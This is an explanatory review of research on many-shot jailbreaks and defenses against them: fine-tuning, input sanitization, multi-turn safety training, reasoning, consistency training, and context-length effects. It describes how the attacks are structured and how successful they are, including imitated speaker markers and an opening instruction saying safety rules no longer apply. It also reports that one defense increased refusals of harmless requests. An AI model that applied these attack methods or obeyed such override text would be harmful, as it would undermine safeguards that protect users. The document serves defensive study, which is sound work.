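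A Bayesian formula can be a good approximation even if the model doesn't carry out Bayesian inference. But random digits are a much simpler case than harmful requests. Safety training deliberately changes how a model responds to harmful requests, and the approximation may not hold afterward.

The Bayesian law ignores the order of the demonstrations, which is one place where it fails for safety. Dai and Patel put the harmful demonstrations first, last, or in the middle of the prompt, between two blocks of harmless ones. Compliance was almost the same when they were in the middle as when they came first. Compliance seems to depend on whether there are harmful demonstrations close to the final request, so a single count n can't fully describe the evidence in a prompt.

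Their results across OLMo-3.1-32B's training stages are also hard to explain as a change in the prior alone. In their fitted model, adding 31 harmless demonstrations multiplied the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 1.4 after supervised fine-tuning. After preference optimization, the factor was about 0.96, statistically indistinguishable from 1. A lower prior would have reduced compliance without changing this factor. In Bayesian terms, preference optimization changed a likelihood ratio, so that ordinary helpfulness no longer counted as evidence for complying with harmful requests.

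## Training that flattened the attack curve

Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning against many-shot attacks raised the curve's starting point but left its slope about the same. In April 2025, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery reported a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned a small open model on about 4,000 examples, and afterward harmful demonstrations had little or no effect on its answers at the prompt lengths they tested. Panickssery had also worked on the earlier study, and both used similar methods. If the newer result holds for longer prompts and larger models, safety training can both delay and limit the harmful behavior a model learns in context.

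### Removing the markers that show who is speaking

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, with special tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Ordinary writing never contains these tokens, so a company that runs the model can delete them from whatever a user submits, which Ackerman and Panickssery call input sanitization. An attacker then can't insert a real assistant turn, so the demonstrations end up inside the user's own message, with ordinary words or symbols imitating the markers.

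If a model relied only on the real markers, it would treat such demonstrations as text a user had pasted in. *Role embeddings*, an earlier interim report by the same two researchers, warned against counting on this. A model can learn an invented format from the prompt and then interpret the imitated turns much like real ones.

The paper measures the effect of sanitization by generating random but plausible-looking markers for each prompt. On the original model, this flattened the attack curve for three datasets of harmful requests but not for a fourth, which consists of insults. The paper's text, however, describes flattening on all four.

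Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitization worked partly because the model was weak. With only 8 billion parameters, it may have failed to work out which invented marker stood for which speaker. A more capable model could probably work this out, so sanitization would protect it less. The earlier results on Claude 2.0 fit this explanation, since unfamiliar labels seemed to make the attack on that model stronger. Sanitization also can't protect a model whose weights are public, because whoever runs the model controls its input.

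### Training the model to recover

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The new training data contained three kinds of examples:

- **Attacks that end well.** Each prompt held between 8 and 49 demonstrations of answers to harmful requests, or between 8 and 65 demonstrations of insults. The final answer was always a proper one: a refusal of the harmful request, or a polite reply to the harmless question. Half of these prompts used the real markers and half used imitations.
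- **Ordinary conversations.** These covered science and everyday subjects, and were there to preserve the model's normal behavior.
- **Number sequences.** The user gave examples of a numerical pattern and the model had to continue it. This was meant to preserve in-context learning.

The researchers updated all of the model's weights in a single pass through the data. They chose about 4,000 examples because the error on held-out data stopped improving at around that number in pilot runs.

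For the attack prompts, the researchers computed the loss (the error that training reduces) only on the final answer. The model therefore learned to answer properly after harmful demonstrations, but was not trained to produce the demonstrations themselves.

The researchers also tried computing the loss on some of the demonstrated harmful answers, to make the model distinguish more sharply between real and imitated speakers. This flattened the curves very well, and the model's own answers still looked good, but the researchers abandoned the method because the model might have been learning the harmful behavior.

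Their caution seems right, because a curve also flattens when a model already assigns high probability to the demonstrated answers. Anil and colleagues had seen this with harmless answers. A flat curve is therefore reassuring only if harmful answers also remain unlikely.

### What happened to the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery tested the models with 0 to 48 demonstrations, using 100 final questions for each dataset. Two of the datasets, Harmful1 and Insults, contained new examples from the same sources as the training attacks. The other two, Harmful2 and Harmful3, came from sources not used in training.

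In the original model, adding demonstrations made harmful answers more likely on all four datasets. Fine-tuning flattened the curves more than sanitization did and often removed the slope entirely. Combining the two worked best, making the curves flatter and harmful answers less likely overall.

The results on Harmful2 and Harmful3 make it unlikely that the model had only memorized the training questions. But on Harmful1, the fine-tuned model's curve still sloped downward. Unfamiliar subject matter can't explain this, because Harmful1 was one of the two sources of training attacks.

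The researchers also generated answers with the longest prompts, which had 48 demonstrations for most datasets and 28 for Harmful3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer was appropriate. The table gives the share rated inappropriate, averaged over the two judges.

| Dataset | Original model | Original model, imitated markers | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, imitated markers |
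|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

For harmful requests, sanitization alone did about as well as fine-tuning. For insults, the attack remained mostly effective after sanitization. Claude rated 73% of the answers inappropriate, but GPT-4 rated only 54% inappropriate. Fine-tuning worked in all four cases.

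These answers provide a check on negative log-likelihood, which can rise simply because a model's style has changed. The model stopped giving harmful answers in most of the cases where it had given them before. On Harmful1, it answered inappropriately about 3% of the time with no demonstrations, 3% with four and 2% with 48, so the demonstrations had no visible effect.

However, the sample is too small to show precisely how rare harmful answers have become. Two inappropriate answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%. The researchers also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Chat products usually pick tokens partly at random, so they could occasionally produce a harmful answer that greedy decoding never would, and an attacker can try many times.

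### Where the trained model might still fail

Ackerman and Panickssery used the remaining slope on Harmful1 to estimate how many demonstrations would make an attack work again. They judged that the original model began to give harmful answers at a negative log-likelihood of roughly 1.0, then extended the fine-tuned model's line to that level. The line reached it at about 2^8, or 256, demonstrations, which would take some 32,000 tokens.

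The estimate depends heavily on the slope. Going from 48 to 256 demonstrations takes about 2.4 doublings. If the true slope were half as steep, the same drop would take twice as many doublings, and the attack would start to work at about 1,370 demonstrations. If the slope were twice as steep, 111 would be enough.

The threshold of 1.0 is also uncertain. The original model's answers to sanitized attacks were nearly perfect, while about 94% of its answers were appropriate after four ordinary demonstrations. The researchers based the threshold on this comparison. But about 94% of answers were also appropriate without any demonstrations, so the attack may not have caused the few bad answers after four. If it didn't, the attack starts to work at a lower score, and the fine-tuned model would resist it for longer than the estimate suggests.

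Researchers could test the projection directly. Ackerman and Panickssery stopped at 48 demonstrations because of the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Meta built Llama 3.1 to handle up to 128,000 tokens, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports attacks on the same model, without this fine-tuning, using as many as 256 demonstrations. Their success rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations. So a straight line may be a poor guide to this model's behavior beyond 48 demonstrations, even before any extra training.

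Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that their flat curves might start to fall in longer prompts. They consider this less likely because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope with hundreds of demonstrations. This is weak evidence, since those long attacks were on models without targeted training, and a model trained on up to 65 demonstrations could plausibly respond differently to 300. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that if the curves did fall, training on longer attacks might be enough to fix the problem.

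### Effects on ordinary use

The researchers checked for two ways a model could resist many-shot attacks: refusing more requests of every kind, or no longer learning from examples at all.

The refusal test used OR-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that look dangerous. On 200 of each, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original did, and its rate of appropriate refusals didn't fall.

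The test of in-context learning was a parity task. The prompt contained between 1 and 64 examples, each pairing a string of 16 ones and zeros with the matching string of the words "odds" and "evens". It didn't explain the rule, so the model had to infer it from the examples. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original.

This is good evidence that the training left ordinary in-context learning intact, at least for small symbolic tasks, though the training data had included number sequences, which are fairly similar to such tasks. A more informative test would check whether the model can still pick up harmless habits from the assistant's earlier turns, such as an unusual answer format. Training on the attack prompts rewarded the model for departing from the assistant's earlier behavior, and it might have learned to do this even when that behavior was harmless. A parity task wouldn't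 reveal such a change because the user supplies the examples.

The conversation tests gave mixed results. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores open-ended conversations out of 10, the original model averaged 7.85 and the fine-tuned model 7.73, a difference easily explained by chance. When the judges saw single answers from long harmless conversations, they rated the two models' answers appropriate about equally often, but they preferred the original's when they compared answers side by side. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, Claude preferred the original's answer in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 22%.

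The fine-tuned model gave plainer answers, with fewer lists and less explanation, but its refusals became more specific to the request. The judges strongly preferred these refusals on Harmless2, one of two datasets that tested refusals late in a long conversation in which the assistant had already refused other harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery expect more varied training conversations to reduce the loss of style. Part of any rise in the attack curve could come from this change in style, so the judged answers are especially important.

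### Earlier attempts by the same researchers

Fine-tuning on this kind of data didn't always work so well. *Role embeddings* tested a way of marking every token with its author, instead of marking only the start and end of each turn. The method adds one fixed vector to the model's internal representation of each token the user wrote, and a different one for each token the assistant wrote. An attacker can imitate a marker in text, but can't change a vector that the software adds.

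They trained Llama 3 with these vectors on about 2,000 examples and compared it with a control model that received the same training without the vectors. Both used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Training with the vectors flattened the attack curve more than the control training did. For insults, the control training sometimes made the model easier to attack.

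The researchers attribute this to Claude having written both much of the training data and the insults in the test. Training on Claude's style may have made any text in that style more likely, including insults. One drawback of the vectors was that the model also learned less from harmless number sequences.

In the later paper, the vectors no longer reliably beat fine-tuning alone, though the researchers tried several kinds at different layers and strengths. They report that this was true even before they improved the training data. Steering the model with vectors while it ran, without training, either had too little effect on the attack or also disrupted normal learning from the prompt.

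The later fine-tuning used twice as many examples, updated all the weights, and added attacks with real markers. Any of these changes could explain why it flattened the curve when the control training in the interim report had not done so reliably, and the researchers haven't yet separated their effects.

### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments of Anil and colleagues differ from the later ones in several ways:

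| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family; a smaller member for reinforcement learning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Demonstrations in training attacks | 1 to 10 | 8 to 49 (harmful requests), 8 to 65 (insults) |
| Most demonstrations in tests | About 30 | 48 |
| Amount of training | Over 1 billion tokens (supervised) | About 4,000 examples |
| What training rewarded | Harmless final answers; in reinforcement learning, a high score from a preference model | Proper final answers, plus ordinary conversation and number sequences |
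| Imitated markers in training | None reported | In half of the attacks |
| Negative log-likelihood | Total over the whole answer | Average per token |

The difference in scoring probably doesn't matter much. If all answers had the same length, dividing the total by the number of tokens would multiply C and K in the power law by the same constant and leave the exponent α unchanged. Real answers vary in length, so the two methods give long answers different weights, but this is unlikely to make a steep curve look flat. The different scoring does mean that readers can't directly compare the heights of the curves in the two papers.

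A larger amount of training can't explain the result either. The 4,000 examples contain at most 8,192 tokens each, so they total no more than about 33 million. That is roughly 3% of what Anil and colleagues used in their supervised experiment, yet it had a larger effect on the slope.

The two supervised experiments used similar losses, since both rewarded a harmless final answer after harmful demonstrations. Reinforcement learning works differently, but Anil and colleagues found that neither it nor supervised training changed the slope.

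Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitated markers. They report that, without such examples, the fine-tuned model didn't generalize beyond its training set. This may well be part of the answer, but a failure to generalize can't be the whole problem, because Anil and colleagues' models kept their slope even on the kinds of attack they had been trained on. The attacks in the interim report also all used imitated markers, and the control training there wasn't reliable.

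Varied markers may also not teach a model who is really speaking. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that models trained to tell speakers apart often rely on superficial cues, and that more varied training data only partly corrects this. A model might, for example, learn to be careful after any long list of unrelated questions and answers. All the attacks in the tests had that form, so this cue would have been enough to flatten the curves. An attack that spread its demonstrations through a coherent conversation might still work on such a model.

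The length of the training attacks is a more promising explanation. Attacks with ten or fewer demonstrations may have failed so often that training had little to correct, whereas the later study included attacks that clearly worked. With 48 demonstrations, the original Llama model gave inappropriate answers to 45% of the Harmful1 questions and insulted the user almost every time. Training therefore pushed the model strongly to change how it responded to long runs of harmful demonstrations.

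The results for harmful answers to harmless questions count against this explanation. Anil and colleagues trained on those as well, and the slope didn't fall either, even though short attacks of this type could succeed. Claude 2.0 insulted users about half the time after only 8 demonstrations. But the trained models weren't identical to the released Claude 2.0, and their success rates at the start of training are unknown.

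Research on another type of attack also suggests that training length matters. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) examined adversarial suffixes. The researchers trained models on suffixes of different lengths and then attacked them with others. Attacks succeeded more often when the ratio

√(length of the test suffix) / (length of the training suffix)

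was higher. This relationship was clear for every model when the same method produced the training and test suffixes, but only for some models when a different method produced the test suffixes.

If demonstrations followed the same rule, the relevant ratio would be √30/10, or about 0.55, in Anil and colleagues' study, and √48/49, or about 0.14, for the harmful requests in the later study. The later model should then be much harder to attack. This is only an analogy, because a suffix doesn't give the model examples to learn from. The suffix study also measured success rates, which can fall when the starting point rises, even if the slope stays the same.

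Model size could also matter. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from harmful demonstrations, and this tendency may be harder to train out of a model that is better at in-context learning. The size of the models in the earlier supervised experiment isn't public, so we can't tell from the existing results whether size matters.

The studies also disagree partly because they tested different ranges. Anil and colleagues tested up to three times as many demonstrations as they had used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery never went beyond their training lengths. Their curves show that training can stop a model from learning harmful behavior within the range used in training, which is more than the earlier study achieved, but not what happens outside that range.

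### An experiment that could settle it

The simplest test would train four copies of one open model on the same number of tokens. Two copies would train on attacks with at most 10 demonstrations, and two on attacks with up to 65. Within each pair, only one copy's training data would include imitated markers. Everything else, including the ordinary conversations, would stay the same.

If training length explains the conflict, both copies trained on long attacks should end up with flatter curves. If the markers explain it, the two copies trained on imitations should do better, regardless of attack length. If only the copy trained with both changes improves, that would mean the changes work together. If all four curves become flat, the difference between Llama and Claude would be the more likely cause. Repeating the experiment on a larger Llama model would test that.

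The attacks used for testing should extend to at least several hundred demonstrations and include kinds of harm that were absent from training. Llama 3.1's context window is long enough for this, since 512 demonstrations would take about 64,000 tokens at 125 tokens each, the length implied by the earlier projection. The researchers would need to score fixed answers both per token and in total, and sample many fresh answers to each request, so that they don't mistake a change in style for a change in safety. They should also repeat the training several times, because a single run can't show whether a small difference in slope comes from the data or from chance.

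## Training on long conversations, training to reason, and how newer models resist

Fine-tuning one small model on many-shot attacks that end in a proper answer largely stopped the attacks from growing more effective as examples were added. Two other methods from 2025 train models to stay safe when an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns. They don't target many-shot attacks in particular, but a later comparison tested both against them. Training a model to reason before it answers might also help, because it could then detect that it is copying a pattern.

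### Safety training for whole conversations

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker begins with harmless-looking questions and works toward a harmful one. The model writes the earlier answers, whereas in a many-shot attack the attacker invents them. Both attacks use the earlier turns to change how the model answers the last question.

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model and a target model against each other. The attacker, built from the open model Zephyr-7B, generated reasoning about the conversation so far before writing each question. The target, either Zephyr-7B or Llama-2-7B, answered for up to five rounds, and the researchers then updated both models. They repeated this three times, sampling 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts each time.

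The objective rewards each answer for how the conversation ends:

1. At a given turn, the researchers take two different answers from the target model, r and r′.
2. The conversation continues from each answer to its end.
3. A reward model that balances safety and helpfulness scores the two endings as R and R′.
4. Training pushes the odds of r over r′ toward e^(η(R − R′)) times their old value, where η (eta) controls how far the model may move in one iteration.

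For example, with η = 1 and a reward gap of 0.7, the odds should double. A harmless-looking answer can become less likely in this way if it tends to lead to a harmful answer a few turns later.

After three iterations, the success rate of the strongest attacking model fell from 74.5% to 23.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 50.5% to 24.0% on Llama-2-7B. The method needs fewer training tokens than training on the last turn alone, but it also has to generate the continuations. By the paper's token counts, the total cost rises by about 20%. (The paper gives 17%, which is the increase as a share of the new total.)

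*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree search to collect training data. The search tries many ways of continuing a conversation and records how often each one leads to a harmful answer. If that share is above a threshold, the turn counts as high-risk, even if the model's answer at that point was harmless. The training data include both these turns and the successful attacks. For each one, the model rewrites its own answer to be safer, and direct preference optimization makes the safer version more likely relative to the original.

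The researchers generated the data by attacking Llama-3-8B. Training on it cut their attack's success rate from 36% to 1.5% on that model, but only from 78.5% to 47.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. The benefit may therefore depend largely on using attacks that work on the model being trained.

### How well this transfers to many-shot attacks

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare them with its proposed defense, which is applied when the model is run. AdvBench, like HarmBench, is a set of harmful requests. The other benchmarks measure general ability.

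| | No extra training | MTSA | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot success rate, HarmBench | 63.5% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Many-shot success rate, AdvBench | 74.8% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 78.1 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 44.3 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.5 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 27.0 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Training time | None | 5.5 hours | 4.2 hours |

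Both methods more than halved the success rate, but about a quarter of the harmful requests in HarmBench still got a harmful answer. Scores fell on every test of general ability. Yan and colleagues had found almost no such loss on the older Llama-3-8B, where the math score was 78.1 before training and 78.4 after. The size of the loss may therefore depend on the model or on how carefully the researchers tuned the training.

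MUSE also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The model's refusal rate rose from 9% to 28% on XSTest and from 8% to 17% on OKTest, two sets of prompts that test for excessive caution. Part of the protection may therefore come from a general reluctance to answer.

The results on other attacks support the same conclusion. The comparison included a more elaborate many-shot attack and two multi-turn attacks, on both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. In every case, MTSA removed 55% to 60% of the successes and MUSE removed 59% to 64%. If the training had mainly changed how the models learn from demonstrations, it should have weakened many-shot attacks more than multi-turn attacks, which build up gradually. Such a uniform reduction looks more like a general shift toward refusal.

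The number of demonstrations behind these rates is uncertain. The main comparison is described as using 32, but Llama's 63.5% appears at 64 in a separate test in the same paper. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate at 32 demonstrations is 39.5% in one part of the paper and apparently 22.0% in the other.

Even with a reliable count, one success rate per model can't show whether training delayed the learning or limited it. Suppose that harmful answers start at 1%, that the evidence from demonstrations grows with the square root of their number, and that the success rate reaches 63.5% at 32. In this invented example, training could bring that rate down to 28% in at least three ways:

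| Demonstrations | Before training | Safer starting point | Slower learning | Some requests always refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 12% | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| 32 | 63.5% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 128 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94% | 44% |

Under the first two explanations, an attacker can recover almost everything with a longer prompt. Under the third, a little over half of the requests are safe at any prompt length. A test with 32 demonstrations gives the same result under all three.

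### Giving a model more time to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues measured whether two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks better when they reason for longer. The researchers varied only the amount of reasoning. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

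Their many-shot tests mostly used arithmetic. The model had to add or multiply numbers, or solve a problem from the MATH dataset. Its instructions were to ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker filled with demonstrations of wrong answers. In each test, the attacker tried to make the model answer with either 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

In all nine combinations of task and goal, longer attacks succeeded more often when the amount of reasoning was fixed, and the success rate of a fixed-length attack approached zero as the amount of reasoning grew. For the goal of multiplying by seven, the success rate rose with more reasoning before it fell, probably because a model that barely reasons can't follow the attacker's pattern.

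One published chain of thought shows how reasoning can help a model reject an answer that its demonstrations suggest. After 22 demonstrations, the model noticed that following the pattern would give 42. It then considered the instruction to ignore the block and concluded that 42 would be wrong.

Reasoning also complicates the attack curve. If c stands for a chain of thought, the probability of a harmful answer a is

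P(a | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(a | prompt, c),

where the sum covers every chain the model might write. A single pass over the prompt is therefore no longer enough to compute the negative log-likelihood, and researchers would have to estimate it from many sampled chains. Zaremba and colleagues instead reported success rates and measured the attacks in tokens. Their results show that more reasoning can offset a longer attack, but not whether some amount of reasoning would be enough against an attack of any length.

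The arithmetic tests also favored the defender. Each problem had one correct answer, and the instructions specified exactly which text to ignore. In a real many-shot attack, the model has to detect without such instructions that it should not follow the demonstrations.

### Where extra reasoning didn't help

The results were less clear for harmful requests. When Zaremba and colleagues ran the many-shot attack with requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, it succeeded less than 5% of the time. When they rephrased the requests in the past tense, the success rate was as high as 25%, and more reasoning didn't clearly lower it.

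The researchers attribute this to ambiguous requests. One rephrased question asked how people had plagiarized academic work without getting caught. The model answered with a general account of plagiarism, which the automatic grader counted as a success for the attacker, although they saw nothing illegal in it. More reasoning can't reduce such successes if the model considers the answer acceptable. This explanation is plausible, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about whether reasoning protects against many-shot attacks on clearly harmful requests.

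A test with human attackers gave more encouraging results. Forty people tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between were all close to 16, so the benefit didn't grow steadily.

An attacker can also use a prompt that makes the model think less. When the researchers combined such a prompt with 64 demonstrations, the attack was considerably more effective than the demonstrations alone on o1-mini, but less so on o1-preview. A developer could detect this attack by looking for unusually short reasoning.

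Asking the models to reason more helped them resist attacks on average, but an unusually long chain of thought didn't mean that the answer was safe. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The models sometimes seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops.

Later studies suggest that the benefit depends on the model and on how the developer deploys it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that open reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 can also become more robust with more reasoning. But when the attacker had access to the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation at run time helps most when a model is already fairly robust,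 and that training on attacked data increases the benefit. If this holds for many-shot attacks, reasoning would add to safety training but couldn't replace it.

### Training a model to ignore part of its context

Consistency training is meant to make a model behave the same way whether or not a prompt contains a manipulative addition. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the simpler one, the model first answers the plain request. The researchers then add the manipulative text and fine-tune the model to give the same answer. In the other version, they train the model to match its internal activity on the two prompts instead of its answers.

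Applying this objective to demonstrations would directly target the slope of the attack curve. The curve is flat if the probability of an answer is the same with any number of demonstrations as with none.

The closest test so far used facts about a person instead of harmful answers. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B 0, 4, 16 or 32 biographical facts about a person. Each fact is innocuous on its own, but together they can lead a model to take on that person's identity. They trained the model on 200 ordinary instructions and on 200 prompts with facts about Hitler, each paired with the model's own answer to the same question without the facts. They then tested it with 44 historical and fictional figures, 43 of whom were not in the training data.

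Training on the model's own answers stopped it from adopting identities at every number of facts tested, and the model still behaved well when the facts described a benign figure. A version that matched activity in some of the model's inner layers also stopped the adoption entirely, but it made the model behave worse when the figure was benign. Two other versions, which matched different parts of the internal activity, worked only partly or inconsistently.

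This is good evidence that training can stop a model from picking up one kind of behavior from its context, at least up to 32 facts. But a biography doesn't demonstrate how to answer harmful requests. The outcome was also a yes-or-no judgment of whether the model spoke as the person, so a small remaining slope could have gone unnoticed.

A theoretical result concerns training on short attacks and testing on longer ones. The suffix experiments in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* varied the number of tokens, but the paper's theorem counts examples in the prompt. It describes a one-layer linear transformer that predicts numbers from N honest examples, followed by M further examples whose inputs an attacker has slightly altered. The upper bound on the trained model's error contains a term proportional to

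N² × M_test² / M_train⁴

M_train is the number of altered examples in training, and M_test is the number in the attack. If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling M_train keeps this term the same.

In the simplified model, this protection also reduces learning from honest examples. The solution shows that stronger attacks in training shrink the matrix that turns examples into predictions, so the model relies less on all its examples. A real language model might avoid this trade-off, since it can tell harmful material from harmless material by its content. The theorem also assumes that the attacker changes only the inputs and leaves the answers correct, whereas a many-shot attack works through the answers it demonstrates.

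### Newer models and plain demonstrations

Many models released since 2024 resist plain harmful demonstrations much better than Claude 2.0 did. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports these success rates on models without any added defense:

| Model | Demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 10.2% on HarmBench, 10.1% on AdvBench |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 10.5% on HarmBench, 10.2% on AdvBench |
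| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 12.1% |

The uncertainty about the number of demonstrations also applies to the first two rows. For the other two models, the success rate still rose as the researchers added demonstrations.

A model can still be easy to manipulate through its context even if this attack rarely succeeds against it. On AdvBench, an attack that gradually escalates a conversation succeeded against GPT-4o every time and against Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.9% of the time. These models may have learned to recognize a long list of harmful questions and answers without becoming much more resistant to other uses of the context.

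The form of the demonstrations also matters for newer models. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) found that GPT-5.4 resisted plain harmful demonstrations but not restructured ones. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues, who also altered their prompts, had much more success against the same model with only twelve demonstrations.

As with MTSA and MUSE, success rates alone aren't enough to determine whether the slope has changed in newer models. How much the rate rises as an attacker adds more demonstrations depends on the slope, but also on how close each request was to succeeding beforehand.

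Measuring negative log-likelihood would help, but companies often don't reveal their models' token probabilities. Outside researchers could instead sample thousands of answers to each request at several prompt lengths and estimate how the probability of a harmful answer changes, though this would be expensive for long prompts. Developers can measure the probabilities directly, and could publish attack curves for each stage of training, as Anil and colleagues did for Claude 2.0.

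## Whether the harmful content of the context matters

A prompt with hundreds of harmful demonstrations is also very long, and refusals might become less reliable as the input gets longer, whatever it contains. If so, part of an attack curve's slope would reflect the prompt's length rather than learning. Most of the explanations so far assume that the attack works because the model learns harmful behavior from the demonstrations.

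Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two explanations by filling long prompts with different kinds of text in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* They concluded that length is the main factor and that harmless or even meaningless text can get a model to answer harmful requests, though their detailed results are more mixed.

### Five ways to fill a context window

The main experiments used six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters and context windows of about 128,000 tokens. The researchers filled the prompts with one of five kinds of text:

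- harmful questions and answers from public safety datasets
- harmless questions and answers from a public training set
- meaningless questions and answers made of lorem ipsum, the dummy Latin that designers use as a placeholder
- essays by the investor Paul Graham
- continuous lorem ipsum prose

The question-answer pairs averaged about 250 tokens, so 512 of them nearly filled the context window. Each prompt ended with one of 50 harmful requests, chosen because models refused them when they were asked directly. GPT-4o judged the models' answers to these requests.

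At full length, the attack success rates were:

| Model | Harmful pairs | Harmless pairs | Meaningless pairs | Essays | Meaningless prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 33% | 76% | 15% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 71% | 10% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 4% | 12% | 16% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4% | 3% | 3% | 9% | 7% |

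Lorem ipsum prose worked better than harmful demonstrations on Llama-3.1-70B, which is hard to explain as learning from examples. Length can't be the whole explanation either, because the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 10% to 87% depending on the text, even though all these prompts were about equally long.

The best evidence that length matters comes from varying the size of the pairs. On Qwen2.5-7B, a prompt of 128 harmful pairs succeeded 2% of the time when each pair had about 64 tokens, 4% at about 250 tokens and 92% at about 1,000 tokens, which filled the context window. However, the longer pairs also contained more harmful text, so the test doesn't fully separate length from content. On Llama-3.1-70B, the same three prompts succeeded 68%, 4% and 88% of the time, so a longer prompt wasn't always more effective.

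### A hostile instruction at the start

The results for Llama-3.1-70B at other lengths are stranger:

| Pairs | Approximate tokens | Harmful | Harmless | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 47% | 83% | 5% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 4% | 90% | 61% |
| 64 | 16,000 | 1% | 33% | 14% |
| 256 | 64,000 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 512 | 128,000 | 85% | 33% | 76% |

With no pairs, the success rate was about 3%. A single harmless pair raised it to 83%, and that prompt, at 250 tokens, is far too short for length to be the cause. Between 8 and 256 harmless pairs, the success rate fell as the prompt grew, whereas it should have risen if length were the cause. Kim and colleagues write that harmless pairs are consistently more effective than harmful ones on Llama models at all lengths, but on this model harmful pairs are more effective from 128 pairs onward.

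The early peak probably depends on the instruction at the start of the prompt. In all the comparisons between kinds of text, the prompt began with a hostile instruction telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied. When the researchers used an ordinary instruction to be helpful instead, the early peak disappeared, but they report this result only for harmful pairs. With the ordinary instruction, Llama-3.1-70B gave no harmful answers with up to 32 pairs. Its rate of harmful answers was at most 6% with up to 256 pairs and 78% with 512.

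The short-prompt results show how different kinds of text interact with a separate jailbreak, but not whether a long harmless conversation would weaken refusals by itself. Testing that would require putting harmless and meaningless text after the ordinary instruction.

Harmless pairs could also weaken refusals through learning, because they show an assistant that answers every question and the model may pick up that habit. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general tendency to respond. However, about 2,000 tokens of continuous lorem ipsum, which contains no such assistant, still raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B to 47%.

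### Close to the end of the window

The sudden rise between 256 and 512 pairs looks more like a failure near the limit of the context window than a gradual effect of length. The 512 harmful pairs alone took up 128,272 tokens, and the instruction, the request and the answer also had to fit. The researchers tested no lengths between about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, so the rise could have started anywhere in that range.

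*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lengthened inputs while barely changing their meaning. Harmful responses rose considerably in Llama 2 and Llama 3 near their maximum input length, but not in Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo. A model's usable context window can also be much shorter than advertised. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), Grok 4 Fast performed much worse on agent tasks at 100,000 tokens, though it supposedly handles 2 million.

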